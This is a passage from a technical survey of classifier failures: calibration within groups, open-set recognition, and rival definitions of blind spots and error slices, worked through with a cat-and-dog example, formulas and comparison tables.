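This formula still rewards expected errors. The search moves towards overconfidence because it re-estimates each input's chance of being wrong after every query. Ignoring distance, a check at confidence 0.65 on a calibrated classifier has an expected reward of 0.35 × 1.05, or about 0.37, while a check at 0.95 has one of 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15, so the search would stay near the threshold. If the queries show that predictions at 0.95 are wrong 15% of the time, the expected reward there rises to 0.45 and the search moves to higher confidence.

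In the experiments, as expected, the new search typically did best on the Amazon reviews and the pet photographs, where overconfidence was more common at higher confidence levels. Its median discovery ratio on the pet photographs was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit search and the least-certain strategy. On both collections of film sentences, overconfidence was greatest just above the threshold, and all the searches had similar discovery ratios.

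### Finding excess errors after calibration

Bennette and colleagues then made the test harder by applying temperature scaling to every classifier before the search. They also tried a different way to choose which images to query. They measured how much they had to alter each image's pixels before the classifier changed its label, and queried the images that needed unusually little alteration compared with others of the same confidence.

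On the pet photographs, the scaled classifier showed very little overconfidence. The bandit search, the coverage search and the least-certain strategy all found errors at almost exactly the rate the scores implied, as the objection predicts. However, the new method found errors at four times that rate after 20 queries and still more than twice that rate after 50. The first six errors were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds that the classifier had labelled "cat". This classifier had also trained without black cats, so it had probably learned to associate pale colours with cats.

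The classifier's scores were about right on average, yet the method found predictions that were wrong much more often than their scores implied. Both can be true at once, as a simple example shows. Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions with confidence 0.95, of which 100 belong to a group it handles badly:

| | Predictions | Expected errors | Actual errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
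| Failing group | 100 | 5 | 23 | 23% |
| Everything else | 900 | 45 | 27 | 3% |
| Total | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 5% |

The total number of errors is exactly the number expected, so a calibration check at confidence 0.95 detects no problem. But the failing group has 23 errors where 5 were expected, which gives a discovery ratio of 23/5 = 4.6 and an overconfidence of 0.18. The other 900 predictions have 18 fewer errors than expected, which offsets the 18 extra errors in the group. Whether the group counts as a blind spot depends on the definition. The example also shows why Bennette and colleagues don't apply their proof to inputs chosen by a search. A search that found this group would give a ratio well above 1 for a classifier that is calibrated on average.

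Temperature scaling cannot fix this because, with two classes, it gives all 1,000 predictions the same new score. A score of 0.77 would be calibrated for the failing group but would make the other 900 predictions underconfident by 0.20.

The objection therefore holds only for the set of predictions whose expected and actual errors someone has compared. A developer who finds 50 errors in 1,000 predictions can't conclude that the scores are calibrated for every kind of input in that set.

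### Calibration within groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem in the context of fairness. Its example is a hypothetical lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a mortgage. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, the predictions are perfectly calibrated for the community but far too low for the members who would reliably repay.

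Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection 𝒞, up to a small tolerance. They define it for the predicted probability of an event such as repayment. Applied to a classifier's confidence, the condition for every group G in 𝒞 and every score c is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c, \; x \in G) \approx c$$

The collection cannot include every possible group, because that would require essentially perfect predictions, which nobody can learn from a limited sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore restrict it to fairly large groups that a simple computation can identify from the data, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes. The groups may overlap and needn't involve race, sex or any other sensitive attribute.

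Their algorithm repeatedly adjusts the predictions until they are close enough to the true rates in every group. In the example above, if 𝒞 contained both the failing group and the rest, the scores would end up near 0.77 for the 100 inputs and near 0.97 for the 900. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a developer can correct any existing predictor this way without making it less accurate, as measured by squared distance from the true probabilities. The labels may well stay the same, in which case the 23 errors remain, but about that many errors are expected when 100 inputs score near 0.77. With a threshold of 0.9, all 100 inputs now go to a person.

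*On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), a paper on skin cancer detection, points out that multicalibration checks only a predefined list of groups and needs many samples to guarantee anything about them. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) considers full multicalibration practically infeasible with more than a few classes, which would rule it out for most image classifiers.

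Even a simple calibration check is unreliable on small groups. If a group has 20 predictions at confidence 0.95, one error is expected, but a calibrated classifier will make three or more about 7.5% of the time. An auditor who flags groups with three or more errors should therefore expect seven or eight false alarms per 100 such groups. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) checked whether a deepfake detector was equally well calibrated across demographic groups and reported a null result. The test videos showed only 70 people, and many frames of one person are not independent evidence, so the test could easily have missed a sizeable gap.

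### How well recent models are calibrated

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 don't support a general claim that neural networks are overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the three newer designs were underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. If ConvNeXt's ECE came entirely from underconfidence, its scores would imply about 232 errors per 1,000 images, but it made 138.

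Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, but it made calibration worse for EVA, another of the newer designs, on heavily corrupted images, raising the ECE by 0.034 at the highest severity. The ranking of the designs also changed on four collections of medical images, where ConvNeXt and the much older ResNet were better calibrated than the Vision Transformer and BEiT. A low ECE on web photographs is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will be well calibrated on medical images.

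When a model states its confidence in words or numbers as part of its answer, the gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.432 and 0.402 for two models that answer questions about images. Training designed to improve calibration lowered these to 0.116 and 0.081, but the stated confidence still hardly depended on the quality of the reasoning behind the answer.

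All these figures are averages, so they could hide groups like the one in the table. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for such groups without specifying candidates in advance. Their software learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the errors in each neighbourhood. They applied it to 12 language models on four benchmarks. In 18 of the 48 model-benchmark combinations, the worst-calibrated region had a calibration error at least 0.06 above the overall figure, and these regions held 41% of the test examples on average. So the hidden errors weren't confined to rare cases, although a person might not be able to describe a region found this way.

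Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also corrected the scores region by region, which reduced the calibration error in the overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening it elsewhere. Temperature scaling lowered the overall error but often made the scores worse where they had been accurate.

Correcting a group's scores requires labelled examples from that group. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, studied what happens when there are none. They trained networks to sort photographs into broad categories, such as "dog" or "fungus", and tested them on subtypes of those categories that were absent from training. These are the results for one network, a ResNet-50, on 25 categories from ImageNet:

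| | Subtypes in the training data | Subtypes absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 60.7% |
| Average confidence | 93.4% | 82.3% |
| ECE | 0.025 | 0.217 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.014 | 0.178 |

For every 1,000 images of absent subtypes, the network made 393 errors, 2.2 times the 177 expected from its scores. For familiar subtypes, the ratio was about 1.4. The gap was smaller in a collection of plant and animal photographs, where training had covered thousands of species. It also varied between categories. The network had trained on 117 subtypes of dog and stayed calibrated on new ones, but it was very overconfident in categories with few training subtypes. Starting from a network already trained on a wider set of ImageNet classes narrowed the gap without closing it.

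Su and colleagues could remove most of the excess confidence by choosing the temperature using images of the subtypes missing from the training data. A developer can't do this in advance because it requires knowing which inputs belong to those subtypes.

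## Unknown unknowns as classes missing from training

Su and colleagues' network was overconfident on new subtypes, but it always had a correct label available, because a new breed of dog is still a dog. A classifier can also receive an input that belongs to none of its classes. If someone gives the cat-and-dog classifier a photograph of a frog, both labels are wrong. A second body of research uses "unknown unknown" to mean a class, like frogs in this example, about which no information was available in training. Handling such classes is called open-set recognition.

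### Rejecting inputs that fit no class

Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, require an open-set classifier to correctly label inputs from its own classes and reject inputs from classes that were absent from training. Koch (2023), in *LORD*, gives face recognition as a typical use, since a system may have been trained on only a few of the people whose faces it receives.

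Geng and colleagues distinguish the problem of missing classes from the older reject option for low-confidence predictions, which still assumes that every input belongs to one of the listed classes. The reject option suits a blurred photograph that could show either a cat or a dog, where a sharper picture would show which label is correct. If "cat" and "dog" are the only classes, a photograph of a frog has no correct label, however sharp it is.

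Walter Scheirer and co-authors formalised the problem in 2013. They called the region far from all training data open space, and treated any known label given there as a risk. Their measure, the open space risk, is a ratio of two volumes:

$$\text{open space risk} = \frac{\text{volume of open space that the classifier labels}}{\text{total volume that the classifier labels}}$$

A classifier labels a point if it assigns the point one of its classes instead of rejecting it. Suppose all possible inputs fill a volume of 100, and the part near the training data has a volume of 10. An ordinary classifier labels everything, so its open space risk is 90/100 = 0.9. A classifier that labels only a volume of 15, including the 10 near the training data, has a risk of 5/15, or about 0.33. Shrinking the labelled region further would lower the risk, but the classifier would also reject more cats and dogs,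 so the formal goal is to minimise a weighted sum of open space risk and ordinary training error. Geng and colleagues concede that open space risk is hard to calculate in practice, because nobody knows in advance where the unknown classes lie.

They also revised a measure of how open a test is. With C_TR as the set of training classes and C_TE as the set of test classes, the revised version is

$$O^* = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2\,|C_{TR}|}{|C_{TR}| + |C_{TE}|}}$$

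Openness is about 0.18 when a classifier trains on five digits and is tested on all ten, and 0 when it is tested only on the five it trained on. The formula counts classes rather than examples, so openness is the same whether the test includes one image from an unseen class or a thousand.

### Four kinds of class

Geng and colleagues sort classes by what training contained. They took three categories from earlier work by Scheirer and co-authors and added a fourth, the unknown known class. Applied to the cat-and-dog classifier, the scheme looks like this:

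| Kind of class | What training contained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Known known | Labelled examples of the class | Cats and dogs |
| Known unknown | Examples labelled as belonging to none of the classes of interest | Cars, labelled "neither" |
| Unknown known | No examples, but other information such as a list of attributes | Foxes, described as having orange fur and a bushy tail |
| Unknown unknown | No examples and no other information | Frogs |

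Each kind calls for a different method. Developers can use the pictures of cars to train an explicit "other" class. They can try using the description of a fox for zero-shot learning, which recognises a class from attributes it shares with familiar ones. They have no information about frogs, so the classifier can only detect that the input doesn't fit the classes it was trained on.

The categories depend on the list of labels. A white dog belongs to a known known class even if every dog in training was black, because the label "dog" covers it. If the labels were "black dog" and "white dog" and training had no information about white dogs, the same animal would belong to an unknown unknown class.

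### Rival versions of the scheme

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same four names but define "unknown known" differently. They apply it to a test sample from a known class, such as a new photograph of a cat. For Geng and colleagues, that photograph belongs to a known known class, and the fox is an example of an unknown known class. A claim that a system handles unknown knowns well could therefore mean that it recognises cats in new photographs, which any useful classifier does, or that it recognises animals for which it has only descriptions, which is much harder.

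*A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (Mundt, Hong and colleagues, 2020) drops the fourth category and defines the other three partly by the model's confidence. Knowns come from the training distribution and receive accurate, confident predictions. Known unknowns are unfamiliar inputs that the model can't predict confidently. Unknown unknowns come from unexplored distributions or classes, and the model's predictions for them are "generally overconfident and false".

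This definition combines a fact about training with a fact about the output. The word "generally" makes it unclear whether overconfidence is required or just typical. If it is required, the claim that models are overconfident on unknown unknowns is true by definition and can't be tested. The categories also leave out some ordinary errors. If a model confidently mislabels a cat from the training distribution, the cat isn't a known, because the prediction is wrong, but it doesn't come from an unexplored class or distribution either.

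Barcina-Blanco, Lobo and colleagues (2023), in *Managing the unknown*, avoid these difficulties by referring only to known and unknown classes. They treat high confidence as a common result of giving a classifier an input from an unknown class, so its frequency can still be measured.

In *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*, Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020) use "unknown unknowns" to mean classes that are present in the training data but mislabeled as other classes. They imagine community clinics that train a classifier on the records of patients with a cough and shortness of breath. Some of the patients have lung cancer, but the clinics have no CT scanner, so their doctors record every case as asthma or pneumonia. The training data therefore includes lung cancer patients but no "lung cancer" label.

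Their remedy is to look for the missing measurement. A first model sets aside the patients it classifies with low confidence. If there are too many, the developers suspect a hidden class and pay to collect several candidate measurements for a sample of patients. They keep the measurement that most improves the model, retrain with it and examine the cases that still have low confidence. Low confidence alone wouldn't be enough to identify the hidden class, because a low-confidence patient might have lung cancer or just asthma that looks like pneumonia.

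This method accepts every high-confidence prediction as safe. If the first model labels a lung cancer patient "asthma" with confidence 0.95, the method doesn't examine that patient further, although the prediction is an unknown unknown in Attenberg and colleagues' sense. Zhang and colleagues make this assumption deliberately. They argue that finding confident errors requires someone who can supply the true label, and even a doctor can't do that without a CT scan.

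### Three photographs

For Attenberg and colleagues, whether an input is an unknown unknown depends on the prediction. For Geng and colleagues, it depends on the training data. Let y(x) be the true class of an input x, ŷ(x) the predicted label, c(x) the confidence and τ the threshold. Let 𝒦 be the set of classes about which training contained any information, including examples labelled "neither" and written descriptions. The two conditions are

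$$\text{error sense: } \hat{y}(x) \neq y(x) \ \text{ and } \ c(x) > \tau \qquad\qquad \text{class sense: } y(x) \notin \mathcal{K}$$

Only the error sense depends on the classifier's output. Training a different network on the same data can therefore change which inputs are unknown unknowns in the error sense, but not in the class sense.

Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier labels three photographs "cat", and the threshold is 0.65:

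| Photograph | Confidence in "cat" | Error sense | Class sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| White dog | 0.98 | Unknown unknown | Known known class |
| First frog | 0.55 | Known unknown | Unknown unknown class |
| Second frog | 0.99 | Unknown unknown | Unknown unknown class |

The white dog is a confident error from a familiar class. The first frog comes from an unknown class, but its low score is a sign that the label is doubtful. Only the second frog is an unknown unknown in both senses. Mundt and colleagues would call the first frog a known unknown and the second an unknown unknown. How they would classify the white dog depends on whether white dogs count as an unexplored distribution.

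If the classifier had a working reject option for unknown classes, it would correctly output "none of these" for both frogs, but frogs would still be an unknown unknown class. If developers instead added frogs to the training data under the label "neither", frogs would become a known unknown class, but the retrained classifier might still label an unusual frog a cat with confidence 0.99.

### Why low confidence is an unreliable sign of an unknown class

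A confidence threshold catches an input from an unknown class only if the classifier gives it a low score. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) found that a threshold helps but is a fairly weak tool, because it rejects uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. *Learning and the Unknown*, a later survey, says that "uncertain is not unknown" and adds that unknown inputs needn't look uncertain to the system. *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition* reports that high scores on unknown classes make the threshold hard to tune, and that a threshold chosen for one set of classes may not suit another.

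A classifier can be confident about an input from a class missing from training partly because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a typical cat produces logits of 9 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", and a frog produces 4 and 0. Both are classified as "cat" with a confidence of 0.98, although the frog's logits are much lower.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* proposed OpenMax, a method that uses this lost information. For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of correctly classified training examples, then fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest distances from that average. For a new input, it gives each of the top-scoring classes a weight between 0 and 1, based on the input's distance from that class's average. It multiplies the class's logit by this weight and adds the amount removed to the logit of an extra class, "unknown". If the frog's weight for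 "cat" is 0.3, the "cat" logit falls from 4 to 1.2 and "unknown" receives the other 2.8. The softmax gives 0.79 to "unknown", 0.16 to "cat" and 0.05 to "dog", so the system rejects the photograph.

Another approach trains the network to be unsure about examples from outside its classes. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult used training objectives that push the scores for such examples towards an even spread across the classes. In one experiment, the classes were handwritten digits, the outside examples were Latin letters, and the unknown test inputs were Devanagari characters. These networks handled unknown inputs significantly better. Mundt and colleagues object that prepared examples can only represent known unknowns, and that training on them guarantees nothing about other unknowns, but they accept that the approach may be sufficient where the range of possible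 inputs is limited.

Recent work still treats overconfidence on unknown classes as unsolved. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on unknown classes that resemble known ones. The researchers add random noise to a trained network's parameters several times, average the resulting predictions and measure how far the average has moved from the original prediction. In their data, the average moved less for unknown classes than for known ones, contrary to what one might expect. They attribute this to predictions on unknown inputs fluctuating in all directions, so that the fluctuations cancel out. The measure separated known from unknown inputs well when the classes were distinct but poorly when they overlapped, so the method adds two further classifiers to sort the remaining cases.

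Zhao and colleagues tested their method on three public datasets, designating half the classes in each as unknown, and report better results than five earlier methods on most measures. However, they made the test easier by putting one-fifth of the samples from the "unknown" classes in the validation set, which they used to choose the amount of noise and the rejection threshold. By Geng and colleagues' definition, a class used to set the threshold isn't wholly unknown. Salehi and colleagues note that OpenMax's settings are also tuned on a validation set that includes unseen classes. Neither procedure shows how well the chosen settings would work on an unknown class that wasn't used to choose them.

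In Su and colleagues' 2026 tests, the network still labelled most images of subtypes missing from training correctly, which limited its overconfidence. An ordinary classifier mislabels every image from a wholly unknown class, so its overconfidence equals its average confidence. That average is at least 0.5 with two known classes, but could in principle be as low as 0.001 with 1,000.

### Citing a result for the wrong sense

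Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier receives 900 photographs of cats and dogs and 100 of frogs. It makes confident errors on 18 of the cats and dogs, and its confidence exceeds the threshold on 60 of the frogs. That makes 78 unknown unknowns in the error sense and 100 in the class sense, with 60 photographs in both groups.

A perfect frog detector would find all the unknown unknowns in the class sense but miss 18 of the 78 confident errors, including the white dog. A search that found all 78 confident errors would miss the 40 frogs with low scores. Describing either result as "finds all unknown unknowns" would mislead readers who had the other sense in mind.

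The usual measures for open-set recognition can hide the difference. *GHOST*, a 2025 method for classifiers with many classes, reports statistically significant improvements on three of them, AUROC, FPR95 and AUOSCR. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input from a known class scores higher than one from an unknown class. FPR95 is the share of unknown inputs the system accepts when its threshold admits 95% of known ones. Both treat the white dog as a known input that the system should accept. If the score is the classifier's confidence, labelling the dog "cat" at 0.98 improves the AUROC, because 0.98 is higher than the score of most frogs. AUOSCR counts a known input as a success only if its label is also correct, so mislabelling the white dog lowers it.

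The remedies also differ. A developer who finds the white dog can add photographs of white dogs under the existing label "dog". This may correct the error, but it does not give the classifier a way to reject a frog. To handle frogs, the developer has to add a class or a means of rejection. A rejection rule based on distance from the training data may also reject the white dog. That would prevent the confident error, but an open-set test would still count the rejection as a mistake because "dog" is one of the classifier's labels.

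## Competing definitions of a blind spot

A developer who responds to one misclassified white dog by adding photographs of white dogs to the training data is assuming that the classifier fails on white dogs in general. Most researchers would call such a group of inputs a blind spot, but four definitions of the term are in use. Some researchers apply it to any confident error. Those who apply it to a group disagree about whether the errors must be confident, how to decide that the classifier does badly on the group, and what makes the inputs a group.

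### Any confident error

Maurer and Bennette write that unknown unknowns "can be thought of as blind spots". In this usage, "blind spot" means the same as "confident error", so the white dog is a blind spot even if the classifier labels every other white dog correctly.

*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that helps people inspect a classifier's mistakes. It uses "blind spots" and "unknown-unknowns" as two names for failure on a group of inputs with similar meaning, so a single misclassified dog would be neither. *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots* describes a neural network that predicts when another network will misrecognise an image. Its abstract covers mistakes on familiar images, images from other sources and images altered to cause errors, and it doesn't require the mistakes to be confident or to form groups.

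Lakkaraju and colleagues use "blind spot" in two ways in the same paper. They call for finding the blind spots of models used in criminal justice because undetected unknown unknowns could be catastrophic, which suggests that a blind spot is an unknown unknown. Later they say that blind spots caused by biased training data are concentrated in particular parts of the feature space, which describes groups of inputs. A count of 200 blind spots could therefore mean 200 mislabelled photographs or 200 kinds of photograph.

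### A region where confident errors concentrate

A computer can represent each input as a list of numbers, called features. These numbers are the input's coordinates in a feature space, where inputs with similar features lie close together. Bansal and Weld describe a blind spot as a region of this space in which a classifier makes systematic errors with high confidence. They credit the observation to Attenberg and colleagues' work on Beat the Machine.

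Bansal and Weld's diagram shows some errors along the boundary between the classifier's two labels, where its confidence is low. Other errors fill two areas well inside the boundary, where its confidence is high, and only these areas are blind spots.

Later papers use similar wording. Lippmann and colleagues describe blind spots as areas where a model "consistently produces high-confidence misclassifications" because of biases in its training data. *What Should You Know?* (Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) calls the partitions of the feature space that contain unknown unknowns blind spots.

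None of these papers specifies what share of the predictions in a region must be wrong for it to count as a blind spot. "Consistently" suggests nearly all of them, while "concentrated" could mean 20% for a classifier whose usual error rate is 2%.

Whether errors form a region or look scattered also depends on the features used to measure distance. In their experiment with cats and dogs, Bansal and Weld measured the distance between photographs from raw pixel values. By that measure, a white dog on grass and the same dog on a dark sofa may be far apart, although a person would group them at once. They suggest that future searches combine several representations.

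Lippmann and colleagues could not count how many blind spots their retraining removed, because nobody has a list of a classifier's true blind spots. Instead, they counted confident errors before and after retraining, and they describe the reduction as indirect evidence. For example, a fall from 300 errors to 240 could mean that one blind spot of 60 errors is gone, or that every blind spot has shrunk by a fifth. As a preliminary check, they also created some blind spots by hand and showed that their method could address them.

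### A group that does much worse than the rest

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, start from a classifier f and a set D of labelled images. A blind spot is a coherent subset Ψ of D for which

$$p(f, \Psi) \ll p(f, D \setminus \Psi)$$

Here p is a measure of performance, such as accuracy or recall (the share of a class's images that the classifier recognises), and D ∖ Ψ is everything in D outside the subset. "Coherent" means that the images share a concept people can understand. ≪ means "much less than", with no set threshold.

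The formula doesn't include the classifier's confidence. If a classifier is 95% accurate on daytime photographs and 60% accurate on nighttime ones, the nighttime photographs are a blind spot whether the classifier's confidence on them is 0.99 or 0.60.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, give a similar definition with an explicit margin. They call a group of examples that share an attribute a slice, and say that performance on a slice S is degraded if

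$$E[\text{performance} \mid S] < E[\text{performance} \mid \text{not } S] - \varepsilon$$

E is an average over the data distribution, and ε is a margin that depends on the application. The experiments measured accuracy and used a margin of 10 percentage points.

Their main example comes from chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a network trained to detect collapsed lungs can learn to detect the drain instead. It then tends to miss collapsed lungs in patients without drains, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. A physician would recognise "collapsed lungs without chest drains" as a meaningful group, even though the hospital may not have recorded which images belong to it.

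### An error slice

Recent papers often use the term "error slice" and measure failure by a loss, a number that is higher for worse predictions. For Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, the average loss in an error slice must exceed the average in the whole population by a margin:

$$E[\ell \mid S] > E[\ell] + \varepsilon$$

They also want the slice to be as coherent as possible. They look for error slices in validation data because a deep network usually fits its training data almost perfectly, so its few training errors are a poor guide to how it will do on new inputs.

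Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, call the same inequality the traditional definition but replace it with a different test. They study object detection, in which a model has to find and outline each object in a picture.

This baseline includes the slice itself. If the slice makes up a share w of the population, then

$$E[\ell \mid S] - E[\ell] = (1-w)\,\bigl(E[\ell \mid S] - E[\ell \mid \text{not } S]\bigr)$$

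If a slice makes up 2% of the population, its gap from the rest of the population is almost equal to its gap from the population as a whole. If it makes up half, the gap from the whole is only half the gap from the rest. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 30% of photographs taken at night and 14% of those taken by day, and the two kinds are equally common. The error rate on night photographs is 16 points higher than on day photographs but only 8 points higher than the overall rate of 22%. With a margin of 10 points, the night photographs count as a failing slice by Eyuboglu and colleagues' formula but not by Yu and colleagues'.

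Whether confidence matters depends on the loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, its average is the error rate and confidence has no effect. Developers often train classifiers with the logarithmic loss, −ln(p), where p is the score for the true class. With two classes, a wrong label at confidence 0.98 has a loss of 3.91 and one at 0.55 has a loss of 0.80, so the more confident error counts almost five times as much.

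With logarithmic loss, a group can also count as an error slice when it contains no errors. If a classifier labels every input in a group correctly but with confidence 0.55, the average loss there is 0.60. If the overall average is 0.10 and the group's loss must exceed it by 0.30, the group qualifies as an error slice. Yu and colleagues guard against this by also reporting accuracy on each slice they find.

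### The definitions compared

| Definition | Unit | Does confidence matter? | Baseline for "worse" | How coherence is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any confident error (Maurer and Bennette) | One input | Yes, it must exceed a threshold | None; the label is wrong | Not required |
| Region of confident errors (Bansal and Weld) | Part of a feature space | Yes | None stated, but the errors must be concentrated | Distance; in related work, a learnable pattern or a human description |
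| Coherent group with poor performance (Plumb and colleagues) | Subset of a dataset | No | The remaining data | A concept that people can understand |
| Error slice (Yu and colleagues; Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | Subset of a population | Only if the loss depends on it | The whole population, plus a margin | Distance, or a named concept that a model can check |

### How to judge coherence

Yu and colleagues judge coherence by distance. They link each input to its k nearest neighbours in the feature space of a separate, pretrained network. A slice's "manifold compactness" is the average number of links from a member to other members. If k is 10 and the score is 8, on average eight of a member's ten nearest neighbours are also in the slice. A larger slice can contain more of its members' neighbours, so Yu and colleagues compare methods on slices of equal size.

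They checked the measure on portraits of celebrities, assuming that a narrower group such as blond men should be more coherent than all blond people. Compactness rose every time they narrowed a group, while variance, which is based on straight-line distance, sometimes failed to fall. This is reasonable evidence that compactness follows meaning for hair colour and sex, but a compact slice in other data may not correspond to anything a person could name.

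A learnable pattern in the errors is a different kind of evidence, one that requires no description of what the errors share. Attenberg and colleagues relied on it when they trained a new classifier on the errors from Beat the Machine.

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues showed crowd workers photographs of rooms and asked them to list the objects that should identify each room, then to name the objects in the parts of the picture that had influenced the classifier. Comparing the two lists shows which concepts the classifier missed and which irrelevant ones it relied on. In one case, it labelled a kitchen "conference room" after missing the oven, microwave, counter and sink and responding to a chair and the ceiling.

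People can find a plausible explanation for almost any single error. In one of Lippmann and colleagues' examples, software replaced "haphazard" with "thoughtless" in a negative film review, and the model then made a confident error. A participant suggested that something haphazard can be intentional, while "thoughtless" implies a lack of planning. This explanation may describe a real weakness of the model or just a difference between the two words, and only tests on other reviews could show which.

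Plumb and colleagues propose a test of this kind. A person writes down what the images in a suspected blind spot share, such as "zebras outside". Researchers then collect new images that fit the description and measure the classifier's performance on them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues begin with a named concept, such as "bicycle at night". A model that handles both images and text scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the phrase. They require both a high error rate among the matching objects and errors that become more common as the match improves. They argue that a high error rate alone isn't enough, because the grouping may be noisy or the model may have reported a false match. To test for the rise in errors, they sort objects with scores above 0.5, fit straight lines to overlapping runs of them, and accept the concept if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

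This rule rejects a concept if the detector misses every object with a score above 0.5, because the error rate is then 100% throughout and every slope is zero. It can also accept a concept because of a single error in a very short run. If five objects have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails only on the last, the slope is 20, a hundred times the required value. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tried requiring a strong and statistically significant rank correlation instead. That version is less sensitive to a single chance error, but it would still reject a concept on which the detector always fails.

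### Four hard cases

The definitions give different answers in four hard cases:

| Case | Any confident error | Region of confident errors | Coherent group worse than the rest | Error slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 70% accuracy and confidence 0.70; 95% accuracy elsewhere | Each error, if the threshold is below 0.70 | Debatable below 0.70; no above it | Yes | Yes |
| Confident errors with no pattern | Each error | No | No | Not if coherence is required |
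| Model equally bad everywhere | Each confident error | Probably not | No | No |
| Failing group that nobody can describe | Each confident error | Yes, if the errors are confident and close together | No | Yes by distance; no by named concept |

Suppose the first group consists of 1,000 photographs taken at night, and the classifier's confidence score is 0.70 for each. It gets 300 of them wrong, exactly as many as its scores imply. All 300 are confident errors at a threshold of 0.65, but none are at 0.75. The group is still 25 points less accurate than the rest, so Plumb and colleagues would count it as a blind spot at either threshold.

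The failing group of 100 in the earlier calibration example is different because its scores are misleading, with confidence of 0.95 but accuracy of 77%. None of the four definitions separates these two groups by comparing confidence with accuracy.

**Errors without a pattern.** Suppose a classifier makes 50 confident errors in 10,000 predictions, and no two have anything in common. These 50 inputs have an error rate of 100%, far above the overall rate, so they satisfy the inequality for an error slice. Under the formal definitions of Eyuboglu and colleagues and of Yu and colleagues, the rule that picks out a slice can depend on both the input and its true label. "Every input the classifier gets wrong" is therefore a valid rule, because the classifier's prediction depends only on the input.

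Only the coherence requirement excludes this set, and Yu and colleagues ask for as much coherence as possible without setting a minimum. A program that follows their definition can therefore return the most compact set of errors it finds, even if no set is compact enough to be meaningful. Lakkaraju and colleagues add that if the available features can't characterise the errors, no algorithm can find them faster than a blind search.

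A classifier with 60% accuracy on every kind of input has no blind spot under any definition that compares a group with other data. If it is confident, it still makes hundreds of confident errors per thousand predictions. A classifier reported to have no blind spots can therefore be very poor.

The comparison also means that a group can become a blind spot, or stop being one, without any change in the classifier's predictions for that group. Suppose accuracy is 70% at night and 72% by day, and retraining raises the daytime figure to 95% but leaves the label of every night photograph unchanged. The night photographs are now a blind spot, and they would stop being one if daytime accuracy fell back to 72%.

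Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's software found poorly calibrated regions that a person might be unable to describe. If such a region also has many errors, it can be an error slice by Yu and colleagues' definition but not a blind spot by Plumb and colleagues'.

Whether a group seems coherent may also depend on who examines it. "No chest drain" means something to a physician but perhaps not to the programmer who examines the X-rays, so a group that nobody can describe today may turn out to be coherent once a specialist has seen it. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that people may struggle to identify the concept even when a slice matches one, so their program also suggests a description.

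### Why a cluster of errors isn't yet a blind spot

Suppose a dataset contains 100 images of zebras with people, and a classifier labels 90 of them correctly. A program that searches for failures returns the other ten. A developer who sees only those ten wrongly concludes that the classifier can't handle such scenes. If the classifier is also 90% accurate on everything else, zebras with people aren't a blind spot.

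Plumb and colleagues use this example to criticise evaluations that judge a search by the error rate of the groups it returns. The program selected those images because the classifier had mislabelled them, so their error rate doesn't show how often the classifier mislabels other images of the same kind. A developer who relied on that rate might pay for thousands of new zebra photographs, or withhold the classifier's predictions on all such scenes and lose nine correct labels for every error avoided.

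A feature that many errors share can mislead in the same way. If 40% of all the animals in a dataset are standing on grass, we should expect eight of 20 misclassified animals to be standing on grass even if grass makes no difference.

Some current methods look only at errors. According to *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), most slice discovery algorithms take a set of error cases and sort them into meaningful groups. The paper proposes a method in which a person confirms that each suggested case is an error and resembles the errors already in the group. This can show that the errors belong together, but not how often the classifier handles similar cases correctly.

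Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, also group only misclassified examples. They study classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use these to predict a label. Because some groups may reflect noise, they rank the groups by how informative they are. One part of the ranking measures how far the members agree on the wrong label:

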